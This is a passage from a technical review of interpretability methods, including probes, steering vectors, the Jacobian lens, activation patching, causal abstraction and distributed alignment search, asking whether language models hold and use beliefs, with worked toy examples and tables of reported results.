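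That is a large effect on answers the model wrote in its own words. But TruthfulQA counts a refusal to answer as truthful, so a vector that made the model more cautious would also raise the score. Li, Patel and colleagues found that pushing harder for truthfulness made the answers less helpful. They could balance the two by adjusting the strength, but a reader who saw the result at only one strength would not know about the tradeoff.

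Choosing heads by probe accuracy can also select many that don't affect the model's output. *COMPASS* (2026), which steers models towards correct reasoning, starts from the observation that properties such as truthfulness can be decoded from several heads, but only a few of those heads affect the output. It counts a head only if changing the head's activation changes the model's answer.

### Directions for reading and directions for writing

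Equally accurate probes can give steering vectors with very different effects. Researchers showed this in Llama 2 with prompts that labelled two Spanish–English translations as true or false and then asked about a third. They trained three kinds of probe on other subjects, such as the locations of cities. The probes were logistic regression (the standard linear probe), CCS, and a "mass-mean" probe, whose direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. The researchers then added the resulting vectors to the model's activations at the end of the third translation.

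They measured P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the difference between the probabilities of the two answers. If its average is D⁻ for false statements, D⁺ for true ones, and D* for false ones after steering, the effect is

(D* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻)

For example, if D⁻ = −0.6, D⁺ = 0.6 and D* = 0.3, the effect is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. A value of 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it calls true statements true. The researchers calculated the reverse effect for true statements in the same way.

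| Training text | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
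| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The probes trained on truth were about equally accurate on the translations, but in the 13-billion-parameter model the mass-mean vector from cities had roughly five times the effect of the logistic regression vector. Most of that gap disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter model.

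A small example shows why the best direction for reading a property may be a poor one for changing it. Let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, let f be an unrelated property that is also +1 or −1, and let the activations be

h = (t + f, f)

A probe with w = (1, −1) computes (t + f) − f = t, so it classifies truth perfectly. Adding w to the activation of a false statement gives (f, f − 1), which the probe classifies as true, but this also lowers f by 1. Adding the difference between the averages for true and false statements, (2, 0), changes t from −1 to +1 and leaves f unchanged. The LEACE formula relies on the same distinction between the probe's direction and the difference in averages.

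But the comparison in Llama 2 may exaggerate the advantage of the mass-mean direction. The researchers scaled each vector so that adding it raised the average false statement's score on the corresponding probe to that of the average true statement. With this scaling, the logistic regression vector is the projection of the mass-mean vector onto w, so it can't be longer than the mass-mean vector and is usually shorter. In the small example, their lengths are about 1.4 and 2, respectively. Testing vectors of equal length would show how much of the gap is due to direction.

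The mass-mean vector also has a weakness that matters more for belief. The earlier network's hidden layer holds b (truth) and c (popular opinion), which agree on 90% of inputs, and its output is c. The averages for true and false statements differ by 2 in b and by 0.8 − (−0.8) = 1.6 in c, so the mass-mean vector is (2, 1.6). If we add it to a false statement that most people reject, the output rises from −1 to +0.6, and the network now affirms the statement. The whole effect comes from c, even though the network appears to be using truth. Adding the probe direction (5, 0) correctly has no effect, because the output doesn't depend on b.

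The mass-mean vector is therefore better when the other properties are independent of truth and worse when they correlate with it. Random vectors won't reveal the problem, because they barely change c. Balancing the training data fixes it. If b and c agreed on exactly half the training inputs, the mass-mean vector would be (2, 0).

The last row of the table suggests that something like this happens in Llama 2. The researchers trained those probes to tell likely text from unlikely text, without truth labels, and on some sets of statements the probes identified truth less accurately than chance. Yet in the 13B model their mass-mean vector had an effect of 0.70 on false statements. The researchers could not explain this effect, but it may have come from likelihood, which correlated almost perfectly with truth in the translations (r = 0.95).

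The statements in this experiment all test factual recall. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that truth directions are reliable mainly for recall and fail when the model has to compute and store intermediate results. They also depend on the layer and on whether the prompt asks the model to judge correctness. A vector that controls answers about Spanish vocabulary might therefore have no effect on answers about a long calculation.

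### From a steering effect to a belief

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) makes the most direct case that probes can find beliefs that models use. Mendozza and Søgaard applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria to language models, with linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. To test use, they steered along the probe directions, which reliably changed the models' behaviour. Probes trained on diverse data gave consistent truth directions across domains, which supports uniformity. Coherence was only moderate. They measured it with calibrated probes, whose probabilities should match how often statements are true, and by testing probes on other datasets.

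The results were most encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, including a minimal form of functionalism. Their study improves on those that only decode, because it tests use alongside the other three criteria. The single-head result also fits the small network in which b and c share units but have separate effects, since information may be easier to separate in a single head than in the full residual stream.

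A steering effect can still fall short of what Herrmann and Levinstein mean by use. In their umbrella example, the model recommends a newspaper after the push, as someone who doubted that umbrellas work would. This shows the altered state combining with other information as a belief does. The model's behaviour would also have changed if it had merely answered "False" when asked about umbrellas or started writing nonsense, but neither change would have shown this.

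Moderate coherence matters here too. Suppose researchers push "The museum opens at ten" towards falsity, and the model denies that statement but still advises visitors to arrive at ten. The push has changed the model's answer about the opening time but not the advice that depends on it. Measuring the effect on related statements would show whether the steered state has the content the probe's label gives it.

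In *Confidence is Not Competence*, Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) decoded what they call a solvability belief, but found that changing it made no difference. This belief is the model's representation, before it starts writing, of whether it will solve a problem. They studied it in Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B. For their mathematics probe, they matched 423 problems that the model had solved with 423 that it hadn't. The two sets had the same mix of topics and almost the same average length (83.2 and 83.1 tokens). A linear probe at the last token of the problem was 74.4% accurate, and nonlinear probes did no better than about 75%.

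They then added or subtracted the probe direction at that token, in the layer where the probe was most accurate.

| Problems and direction of the push | Probe reading before | Probe reading after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics, towards "solvable" | 0.04 | 0.97 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Logic puzzles, towards "solvable" | 0.11 | 0.95 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| Coding, towards "solvable" | 0.08 | 0.96 | 10.9 | 10.8 |
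| Planning, towards "solvable" | 0.15 | 0.94 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Hard mathematics, towards "unsolvable" | 0.94 | 0.05 | 91.3 | 91.2 |
| Logic puzzles, towards "unsolvable" | 0.91 | 0.08 | 89.5 | 89.7 |
| Coding, towards "unsolvable" | 0.95 | 0.06 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| Planning, towards "unsolvable" | 0.89 | 0.11 | 90.4 | 90.4 |

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the belief reflects the model's reasoning but doesn't influence it. The second half of the table is more informative because expecting to succeed won't help a model solve a problem beyond its ability, but expecting to fail might make it give up on problems it could have solved, which these models didn't do.

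Their conclusion is too strong, however. The readings in the table come from the probe that supplied the steering vector, so they would have changed whether or not the model's expectations did. Li and colleagues edited several layers of Othello-GPT because they thought a change to a single layer was unlikely to work. Sanyal and colleagues edited one layer at one token, and the model can still attend to the unedited text of the problem while writing a long solution. They also don't report how the results varied with the strength of the push, or whether it changed any other behaviour. A change in the confidence the model expressed, for example, would have shown that the edit had reached something the model uses.

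Accuracy is also an odd test of this belief. A student's expectation of passing an exam may affect whether they sit it, how long they spend on it and how they talk about it, but it affects whether a particular proof is right much less. Other researchers studied when a model retracts an answer it has just given, which is a behaviour closer to the belief. They trained a probe to predict whether answers were correct, and the model retracted only answers that the probe classified as wrong. Steering towards "wrong" made the model check its answers further and changed its attention.

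These two results are compatible. A state that represents an answer as wrong could lead the model to retract it, even if a state that represents a problem as solvable has no effect on the solution. A steering experiment tests whether a state affects a particular behaviour, so a null result on one behaviour doesn't rule out an effect on others.

### Steering what a model represents a character as believing

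Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, studied attributed beliefs in 12 models from the Llama 2 and Pythia families. In one of their stories, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. The story has two versions, which differ in whether Noor sees the swap. This separates her belief from the facts, because the statement "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" is true in both versions, but Noor believes it only if she saw the swap.

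Probes for the facts were almost perfectly accurate, reaching 95% even in the smallest model. Probes for the character's belief reached around 80% accuracy in Llama 2 13B and 60% in Pythia 12B, and were more sensitive to irrelevant changes in the prompt. When Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the labels, the probes for the character's belief did no better than chance.

For steering, they compared Inference-Time Intervention with contrastive activation addition, which doesn't use a probe. It subtracts the activations for each story with the wrong completion from those for the same story with the right completion, averages the differences, and adds the result at every token the model generates. The table gives the percentage of stories for which a model answered both versions correctly.

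| Model | What the model had to infer | No steering | Inference-Time Intervention | Contrastive activation addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B chat | Belief, from what the character saw | 47 | 59 | 91 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | Action, from what the character saw | 38 | 47 | 54 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | Belief, from the character's action | 31 | 48 | 87 |
| Llama 2 70B | Belief, from what the character saw | 78 | 78 | 95 |
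| Llama 2 70B | Action, from what the character saw | 48 | 50 | 73 |
| Llama 2 70B | Belief, from the character's action | 32 | 37 | 83 |

Requiring the right answer in both versions guards against a vector that just favours "almond milk", which would help in the version where Noor sees the swap and hurt in the version where she doesn't. Bortoletto and colleagues also calculated each model's vectors only from the task in its first row, so the vectors improved action prediction even though they weren't built to change it.

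It is less certain what the vector represents. It comes from the contrast between right and wrong answers, so it may make the model attend more closely to the story in general. Bortoletto and colleagues also tested stories in which the event was irrelevant, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the latte, and steering improved the results there too. They reasonably take this as a sign that steering does no harm, but it also suggests that the vector does more than strengthen representations of mistaken beliefs.

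To show that a particular belief the model attributes to a character drives its story, researchers would have to change that belief. In the version where Noor misses the swap, they could push the model's representation of her belief from "oat milk" to "almond milk". If the model then had her apologize to the customer and fetch another carton, while still representing the contents of the pitcher correctly, it would be using the belief it attributes to her to predict what she does.

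### When the vector pushes the output directly

A steering vector can change an answer without any later layer responding to it. Because layers add to the residual stream rather than replace it, anything the researchers add at the last token is still present after the last layer unless something cancels it. Let u be the vector the model uses to score "Yes" minus the vector it uses to score "No". If we ignore the final rescaling, the push changes the difference between the two scores by

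α(u·v)

With α = 4 and u·v = 0.5, the logit difference rises by 2, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" over "No" by e² ≈ 7.4. Researchers can calculate this direct effect and subtract it, or remove the part of v that lies along u before they steer.

Researchers can also push at an earlier token. In the Llama 2 experiment, they added the vectors at the end of the translation, and the model answered after the further words "This statement is:". The vectors could affect the answer only through attention, so the simplest version of the objection fails. But attention could still have carried a signal that merely meant "say TRUE".

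Researchers can test whether a vector merely promotes "Yes" or "TRUE" by changing the question. Suppose they push the activations for a false statement towards "true" and ask whether the statement is false. A model that now represents the statement as true should answer "No", but a vector that merely promotes "Yes" or "TRUE" will push the answer away from "No". Yu and colleagues told their models to answer "Yes" if a statement was accurate and "No" if it wasn't, so both explanations predicted the same answer.

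Predictions and beliefs can also differ over time. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) studies models reading sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes that move between hidden states and produce a symbol at each step. The belief state is the set of probabilities that an observer who knows the process would assign to the hidden states, given the symbols so far. Linear probes recovered belief states from the activations of ordinary language models. Across 40 processes, the probes' advantage over controls, such as one based only on next-symbol predictions, varied with how much extra information the belief state contained in theory.

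In Mess3, one of the processes, the belief state and the next-symbol probabilities are linear functions of each other, so no linear probe can show which one a network represents. Steering along the probe's direction would leave the same ambiguity. A process with the following two hidden paths would be more useful.

| Hidden path | Next symbol | Symbol after that |
|---|---|---|
| A | x | y |
| B | x | z |

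Suppose a model predicts x and then y when it believes A, but x and then z when it believes B. If researchers push its belief from A to B, it should still predict x, and then predict z instead of y. A vector that acts directly on the next prediction would not be expected to produce that delayed change. The same design would work for ordinary facts if the question required another step of reasoning to get from the steered fact to the answer.

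### Choosing directions by their effects

Unlike a probe's training, the Jacobian lens takes account of the layers after h. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find directions by their average effect on what a model says. For layer ℓ, they calculate

J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The derivative measures how a tiny change to the activation at layer ℓ and token t changes the final-layer activation at the same or a later token t′. Gurnee and colleagues average it over tokens and a thousand prompts to get J. Combining J with the vectors that score output words gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary. Each direction shows how changes at layer ℓ make the model more or less likely to say that word, now or later.

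In the network that holds b and c but outputs only c, the derivative with respect to b is zero, so the lens would correctly show no effect from b, even though a probe can decode b perfectly. But because the lens averages derivatives across prompts, it can miss effects that depend on context. In the earlier network with y = g·b, the derivative with respect to b is g. If half the prompts called for the truth and half for a lie, the average of g would be zero, and the lens would miss b even though b determined every answer.

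Lens directions also do little to answer the worry about direct pushes, because they are defined as the directions that make the model say certain words. Effects on behaviour beyond those words are better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues report that a model can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences when this part of its activations is suppressed, but it struggles with more complex reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the new representations reversed most of the improvement.

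These results suggest that models reason with some of the same representations they use to report things, which is roughly what one would expect of an occurrent belief. But the lens finds concepts that correspond to single words, such as "fake" or "done", and a belief is about a whole proposition. A representation of "fake" might mean that the model believes its situation is fake, suspects it might be, or is considering what a fake situation would look like. A probe with well-chosen labels can help distinguish these possibilities, so the two methods are most useful together.

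### Activations that never occur naturally

A large push can also create activations unlike any that the model produces on real text, where its later layers may behave in unusual ways. Suppose b is always +1 or −1, and the output is

y = c + max(0, b − 2)

The second term is zero for every natural value of b, so b never affects the output in normal use. If researchers add 3 to b when it is +1, it becomes 4 and the output rises by 2. A random push of the same length would usually have a smaller effect, and pushing the other way would have none. Someone who used only the random control would conclude that the model uses b. Varying the strength of the push would expose the mistake, because the output doesn't change until b passes 2, which is outside its natural range.

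Even when the steering strength keeps the steered property within its natural range, the resulting combination of properties may be unnatural. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random whole numbers and studied how it represented their average and spread. As the average changed, the activations moved along a curve. Steering in a straight line between two points on the curve shifted the model's predictions towards the new average but also made them more spread out. Steering along the curve changed the average with little effect on the spread.

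For example, suppose natural activations lie on a circle of radius 1, the angle encodes the average, and the later layers use the distance from the centre as a measure of certainty. The point halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has the correct angle for an intermediate average but is only 0.71 from the centre. The model would predict the correct average with too little certainty. An independent reproduction confirmed the steering results but couldn't match some of the paper's other figures on how smoothly the probe directions vary, even with the original code.

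This example concerns numbers, and nobody knows whether beliefs about ordinary facts lie on similar curves. If they do, a straight push might weaken the model's confidence in many things at once, and researchers could mistake the resulting uncertainty for a change of belief. They can test for this by comparing steered activations with natural ones and checking whether other properties have changed.

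An edit that puts the model in an unnatural state can still give a useful result. Li and colleagues tested some Othello boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, and the model's predictions followed the rules about as well on those boards as on reachable ones. A network that had merely broken down would not have kept following the rules. When an edit produces a specific, sensible response to a situation that never occurred in training, the unfamiliarity of the activation makes the result more impressive.

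### Control and ordinary use

Even a clean, natural-sized push shows only that a state can control behaviour. The network described earlier makes two copies of b and outputs the sign of their sum. When both copies are +1, adding −3 to the first makes the sum −1 and reverses the output. Adding −2, the natural difference between +1 and −1, makes the sum and the output 0. Erasing the first copy leaves the output at +1. The network normally uses both copies, but the strong push makes the first look decisive and the erasure makes it look irrelevant.

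Researchers can better test whether a model ordinarily uses the direction v by comparing the effect of steering with natural variation. Suppose that raising the component along v by 1 raises a model's score for "true" by 0.5. Among otherwise similar unsteered statements, those whose component is higher by 1 should then also score about 0.5 higher. If they don't, steering is probably acting through something that contributes little to the model's usual answers. In the network with y = c + max(0, b − 2), for instance, natural differences in b would predict no difference in the output when c is held fixed.

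The Llama 2 experiment uses a related scale, on which an effect of 1 means that shifting the state by the typical difference between true and false statements produces the full typical difference in answers. In the 70B model, pushing true statements towards false had effects of 0.89 to 1.00, using vectors from statements about cities, with or without their negations. Pushing false statements towards true had smaller effects, of 0.55 to 0.81. If the model's answers depended on only one truth direction, the effects should be about equal both ways, so something else probably contributes to its judgement that a statement is false.

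The size of the push, the choice of direction and the shape of the natural activations all cause trouble because the researchers construct the new activation themselves. They can avoid much of the trouble by copying an activation that the model produced on another input.

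## Swapping internal states between inputs

Researchers call this method activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". It takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt.
2. Record the activation of one part of the model, such as an attention head or the residual stream after some layer.
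3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but put the recorded activation in place of the one that the model computes there.

If the model now answers "Paris", that part probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

The earlier network holds both b (truth) and c (popular opinion) and outputs c. Copying b alone from a false statement into a true one leaves the output unchanged, which is correct because the output depends only on c. Copying the whole layer also copies c, so the output changes whenever popular opinion differs between the two statements. Patching a whole activation can therefore show that something in it affects the output, but not which part. In the last layer, a patch at the final token always carries over the other run's answer, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone.

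### Predicting the answer to a swap

To find out what a patched state represents, researchers first write their hypothesis about how the network computes its answer as a small causal model with named variables. An interchange intervention sets one of these variables to the value it would have had on another input. The researchers make the same swap in the causal model and in the network, and check whether the answers agree.

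Suppose a language model reads a statement, followed by either "Is it true?" or "Is it false?", and answers "Yes" or "No". The hypothesis is that it represents whether the statement is true as b (+1 or −1) and the question as q (+1 for "Is it true?", −1 for "Is it false?"), and then computes

y = b·q

where +1 means "Yes". For a true statement and the question "Is it false?", y is −1 and the answer is "No". The table shows how this answer should change when we copy a state into the run from one of two others.

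| What the copied state represents | From a false statement with "Is it true?" (answer "No") | From a true statement with "Is it true?" (answer "Yes") |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | Yes | No |
| The question | Yes | Yes |
| The answer itself | No | Yes |
| Nothing the model uses | No | No |

No two rows are the same, so these two swaps can distinguish all four possibilities. In the top-left cell, both original runs end in "No", but copying the belief state from one to the other should make the model answer "Yes". A state that merely promoted the word "No" could not have this effect.

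This is a stricter test than steering. Steering usually predicts only that one answer will become more likely, whereas an interchange intervention predicts a particular answer for each pair of inputs, and sometimes that the answer won't change. It also uses a value that the model itself produced, so the researchers have no strength α to choose. In the network with the output c + max(0, b − 2), a swap can only move b between −1 and +1, so it avoids the misleading effect of a large push. (The patched run can still contain an unnatural combination, since the copied state now sits among activations from a different input.)

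Researchers score a hypothesis by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. The score means little unless the reader knows which input pairs were used. If the hypothesis predicts no change for most of the swaps, it will score well even when the swapped state has no effect on the answer.

### Causal abstraction

The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to explain what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Let L be a detailed system, such as a neural network, and H a simpler causal model. A map τ translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The simpler model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention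 i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the network after the intervention, and Run gives the values that its variables then take. The equation means that intervening on the network and translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and running the simple model under it. The simple model therefore has to match the network under interventions as well as without them.

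One of their examples is a network that takes four numbers, checks whether the first pair matches and whether the last pair matches, then reports whether these results agree. Two of its hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂. The simple model has a single variable for whether the first pair matches, and this variable corresponds to the two units together.

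For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair differs and the two units hold (1, 0). If we copy both units from an input that begins with 0, 1, they become (0, 1). The first pair still counts as different and the output stays the same, as the simple model predicts. If we copy only the first unit, they become (0, 0), and the network continues as if the first pair matched, although it differed in both inputs. Swapping part of a representation can create a value that neither run contained.

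In terms of the Ramsey sentence for a belief-like state, interchange interventions test the half that probes leave out, the state's effects.

### Distributed alignment search

In a trained language model, researchers don't know in advance which units to swap, and the property they are looking for may lie along a direction that involves thousands of them. Let v be a vector of length 1. To swap only the component along v, from a source activation s into the activation h, they compute

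h′ = h + (v·s − v·h) v

The earlier network with h = (b + c, b − c) shows why this helps. If b and c are both +1 in the run we are changing and both −1 in the source, then h = (2, 0) and s = (−2, 0). Copying the first unit changes both properties, and copying the second changes neither. If we instead swap the component along v = (1, 1)/√2, then v·s − v·h = −2√2, so h′ = (2, 0) − (2, 2) = (0, −2). This is the activation for b = −1 and c = +1, so the swap changes only b.

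Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns which direction, or subspace of several dimensions, to swap. The researcher supplies a causal hypothesis and many pairs of inputs. With the network's weights fixed, training adjusts the direction v until swaps along it make the network give the answers the hypothesis predicts. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

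DAS is a less independent test than a swap along a direction chosen beforehand, because its training uses the network's answers. It selects whatever direction produces the predicted answers, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

### Beer, coffee and tea

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used interchange interventions to study how models track what characters believe. They wrote a set of stories called CausalToM, in which two characters each do something to an object. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to answer a question such as "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" If the characters can't see each other's actions, the right answer to the same question about the bottle is "unknown". They studied three models and used 80 cases per experiment, all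 of which the model had answered correctly. The layer numbers below are for Llama 3 70B.

Prakash and colleagues hypothesise that the model numbers the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. At the word "coffee", it stores the drink's number along with those of its character and container. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their numbers to find the drink's number ("second"), then uses that to find the word "coffee". They call each of these steps a lookback. The number at the later token works as a pointer, which attention matches with a copy of the same number stored earlier in the text.

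To test the last step, they paired each story with another that reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks.

| | Original story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | Bob, bottle, beer | Carla, cup, tea |
| Second sentence | Carla, cup, coffee | Bob, bottle, another new drink |
| What Carla believes the cup contains | coffee | tea |

They copied the activation at the final token of the second prompt into the original run, one layer at a time. If this activation contains the word "tea", the answer should change from "coffee" to "tea". If it contains only a pointer to the first drink, the answer should change to "beer", because beer is the first drink in the original story. When they copied the activation at any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer". When they copied it at any layer after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers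 52 and 56, the model therefore seems to use the pointer to fetch the word.

"Beer" is much better evidence than "tea". Neither run would have produced it, and the second story doesn't mention beer, so the patch can't have copied the word from there. General damage might have made "coffee" less likely, but it would be unlikely to produce "beer" at one depth and "tea" at another. It is still somewhat unclear what the pointer represents, because with only two drinks, "the first drink" and "not the last drink" are the same drink.

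The researchers also tested the earlier lookup by swapping activations at the drinks. This time, the second story had the same characters, containers and drinks, but its two sentences were in the opposite order. They replaced each drink's activation with the one at the same word in the other story. The activation at "beer" then matched Carla and the cup, so the model should answer "beer". Its answers fitted this prediction best when the swap was made in layers 33 to 38.

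Another experiment shows how a hypothesis can explain why a swap has no effect. Changing the numbers at the characters and containers should not change the answer, because both the numbers stored at the drinks and the pointer change, and they still match. When the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model switched to the other drink for swaps in layers 20 to 34. Without the hypothesis, someone who made the simpler swap might have concluded that the model doesn't use these numbers.

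Prakash and colleagues then added sentences about what the characters could see, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." To change the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink, they copied activations from a story in which the character could see the other's actions into one in which the character couldn't. This worked at the sentence about visibility in layers 10 to 23, and at the question and answer after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when they made both swaps together. This would be expected if the model was matching a pointer with a stored copy, since changing only one of them would break the match. They acknowledge that they can't determine from two-character stories exactly what information this lookback retrieves.

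All of these results concern beliefs the model attributes to others, not any beliefs of its own. They are more specific than the steering results of Bortoletto and colleagues, because each swap should make the model answer with one particular drink.

But it is less clear that the swapped state represents a belief. In the stories without visibility, Carla either knows what a container holds or has no idea. Whenever the right answer is a drink, the container really holds that drink, so the model might use the same lookups to answer a question about the container that doesn't mention Carla. The visibility experiments test this better because they change what a character can know without changing the drinks. Prakash and colleagues also report that the mechanism generalizes to BigToM, an existing set of stories for testing whether models can reason about what people think.

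Some swaps replaced the whole activation and others replaced only a learned subspace of it. Both kinds produced the same pattern in the experiments on the last step. This is reassuring, because swapping only a subspace can produce an effect that doesn't occur in the model's normal computation.

### How a partial swap can create an effect

Let a network's activations be (b, d) and its output d. On every natural input, b is +1 or −1 and d is 0, so the output is always 0 and b has no effect on it. Now take v = (1, 1)/√2 and swap the component along v from (−1, 0) into (1, 0). Since v·s − v·h = −1/√2 − 1/√2 = −√2, the result is

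h′ = (1, 0) − √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1)

The output changes from 0 to −1. No other swap in the table has any effect.

| What we swap | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
| b | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| d | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The component along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion. They call b causally disconnected, because it differs between inputs but can't affect the output, and d dormant, because it can affect the output but doesn't vary. The diagonal direction combines the two, so the swap adds half the difference in b to d. If b represented truth, a researcher who made only this swap would wrongly conclude that the network's output depends on b. DAS is likely to find such directions, because it searches for swaps that change the output.

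Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They used texts like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 that use this signal to copy the other name. The small neural network inside layer 8 seemed to contribute very little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction representing the repeated name's position in that network's hidden units, and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

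The main measure is the average percentage by which a swap reduces the difference between the model's score for the right name and its score for the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average. The table also gives the percentage of swaps that made the model answer with the wrong name.

| Where | What they swapped | Loss of preference (%) | Wrong name (%) |
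|---|---|---|---|
| Network in layer 8 | Whole activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Network in layer 8 | DAS direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Network in layer 8 | DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Residual stream | Whole activation | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream | DAS direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream | DAS direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

In the layer 8 network, swapping everything slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, while swapping one direction cut it almost in half. Most of that effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't influence the output. A direction can contain such a part because the weights after the hidden units turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after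 replacing this network's weights with random ones.

The direction found in the residual stream is a good example of a successful search. Swapping activations along this direction had a similar effect to swapping the whole activation, and removing the direction's disconnected part (the part that the main name-copying heads can't read) made little difference. The direction was also close to the one those heads are most sensitive to, with a cosine of about 0.78, whereas the cosine for random vectors with the same number of dimensions would be around 0.03.

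The illusion can also affect claims about where a model stores a fact. Makelov and colleagues made the larger GPT-2 XL give the wrong location for a landmark, such as "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower, by swapping its activation along particular directions. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of those directions, and swapping the whole activation did almost nothing. Someone who saw only the first result could easily think they had found the model's belief about the Eiffel Tower.

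### Is the illusion an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, disagree with this description. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they say that these directions simply reflect how the network represents information.

We can express their view in the small example by defining m = b + d and n = b − d. The output d is then (m − n)/2. On natural inputs, m and n both equal b, so we can describe the network as using b twice, with two effects that always cancel. Swapping along the diagonal changes m to −1 and leaves n at +1, so the output is (−1 − 1)/2 = −1. On this description, the swap has separated two real effects.

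Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent in a toy network, but think it implausible that so many layers of a real language model contain pairs of states whose effects cancel. This disagreement matters little for explaining behaviour by beliefs. On either description, changing b the way natural inputs do doesn't affect the output, so b doesn't explain what the network normally does.

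Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion can reject a plainly genuine direction. They use an example from Makelov and colleagues, a network that turns a number x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal, so swapping its value from an input of 5 into an input of 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. This unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that a swap along this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the original increase.

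This calculation depends on the vector's length. The swap formula requires a vector of length 1, and if we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the swap gives h′ = (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Rescaling therefore restores the whole effect, whereas Wu and colleagues say it would reduce the effect further. The test still fails in this network because the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes it. When we remove the disconnected part, a network with a single output has only one direction left, and swapping along it always copies the source's output.

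The results for GPT-2 Small are harder to dismiss, but Wu and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that the swap in the layer 8 network changed only about 4% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In their own experiments, a direction in the residual stream reached about 70%, and DAS had reached about 85% in another model, Alpaca. The second is that a loss of preference can look large when the behaviour barely changes. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half.

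Their example is correct, but GPT-2's preference was much stronger than the one in the example. For an average sentence, GPT-2 gave the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one, and cutting the logit difference by 46.7% would still leave the right name about 6.5 times as likely. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a substantial effect for one part of a model, since three such parts together would change the answer. But a researcher who insisted on high interchange intervention accuracy would not have accepted this direction.

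The criticism of the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction can pass that test by making the model return the source's answer, so passing doesn't show how the model recalls facts in general. This criticism doesn't apply to the GPT-2 Small experiment, where the test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

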